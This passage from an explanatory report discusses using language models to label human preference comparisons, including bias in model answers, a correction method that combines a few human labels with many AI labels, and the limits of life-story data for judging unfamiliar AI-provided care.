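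Some of the errors in effect size may arise because models answer more consistently than people. If people answer at random 30% of the time and a model does so 9% of the time, the same preferences produce effects 1.3 times as large in the model's answers. Abdel Haq and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing ratios of weights, in which the effect of random answers cancels out. This may be one reason their results look better. The age of the models can't be the whole explanation, because both studies included GPT-4o.

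Language models can also reproduce the biases that developers want to remove. In the budget experiment by Horton and colleagues, describing a budget as the current one multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 2.5 for GPT-4 and 1.4 for GPT-4o. The multipliers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model fell between these figures. The tested models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The tested models may also have learned about the effect from texts describing the original study.

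One practical advantage of language models is that the same model can judge every version of a question, because it has no access to its earlier answers unless someone supplies them. A person who saw both versions of the care question would probably notice the swap. Researchers can therefore use a model to find confusing wording or strong order effects before they pay for a human survey.

### Combining a few human labels with many AI labels

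Developers can also have a language model label most comparisons and use a small number of human labels to estimate its errors. For a simple percentage, the correction is

corrected share = AI's share on all its comparisons + (people's share − AI's share, where both answered)

Suppose a language model judges 10,000 pairs of human-run and AI-run weeks and picks the human-run week 56% of the time. People and the model then both judge another 500 pairs of the same kind, and people pick the human-run week 70% of the time while the model picks it 54% of the time. The corrected share is 56 + (70 − 54) = 72%.

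How much human work this saves depends on how often the model and people disagree. If they disagree on 20% of the 500 pairs, the corrected share has a standard error of 1.9 points, barely better than the 2.0 points from the human answers alone. But if they disagree on only 5%, and the model picks the human-run week in 68% of those pairs, the standard error falls to 1.1 points, about what 1,700 human answers would give on their own.

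Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to training in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. They calculate the loss on the AI labels, use comparisons labelled by both humans and the AI to estimate how much the AI's errors changed that loss, and subtract that estimate. If the human labels come from a different mix of comparisons, the method gives more weight to the comparisons that resemble the AI-labelled set.

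In one of their tests, a small language model wrote film reviews. The researchers flipped 40% of the labels at random, then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the data. After ordinary training on this mixture, the model's reviews were more positive than those of the original model 83.9% of the time. The correction raised this to 93.3%, close to the 96.1% from training on entirely correct labels.

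However, the "human" labels in this test came from another language model, and random flips are a mild form of bias. If 70% of correct labels favour Week A and someone flips 40% of all labels at random, 54% still favour it. A shared unease about machines, unlike these random flips, can reverse the order.

The method also assumes that the human labels are right. If people choose Week A out of unease, and unease affects the language model's answers less, the correction treats the difference as the model's error and restores the effect of unease. The human labels must also cover the same kinds of comparison as the AI labels. If people judged only human-run weeks, no reweighting could show how large the language model's errors are on AI-run weeks.

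### Lives that nobody has led

The life-story results have a similar gap. Everyone in the stories died between 2000 and 2019, so none of them could have lived in Week B. The stories can show how GPT-5.4 weighs income against longevity, but not how it would value AI care.

Suppose one language model scores a week only by how well the woman fares, and another adds 3 points whenever humans look after her. If humans provide the care in every test story, the second model adds 3 points to both options in each comparison, so the two models make identical choices. They could agree with each other, and with people, on thousands of comparisons between familiar lives and still disagree about Week B.

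The writing that language models learn from adds to the problem. Many people have written about marriages, jobs and illnesses they have lived through, but writing about a life like Week B has to come from people imagining it, such as novelists and journalists, who may share the survey respondents' unease. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't yet be certain whether language models recover people's preferences or reproduce biases that look like preferences.

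A language model that predicted people's choices perfectly would reproduce their bias. If 70 of 100 people choose Week A because Week B is strange, the most accurate prediction of a person's choice is Week A. To check whether the model is right about the woman's welfare, developers would need reports from people who had lived in Week B, but they turned to the model because they lacked such reports.
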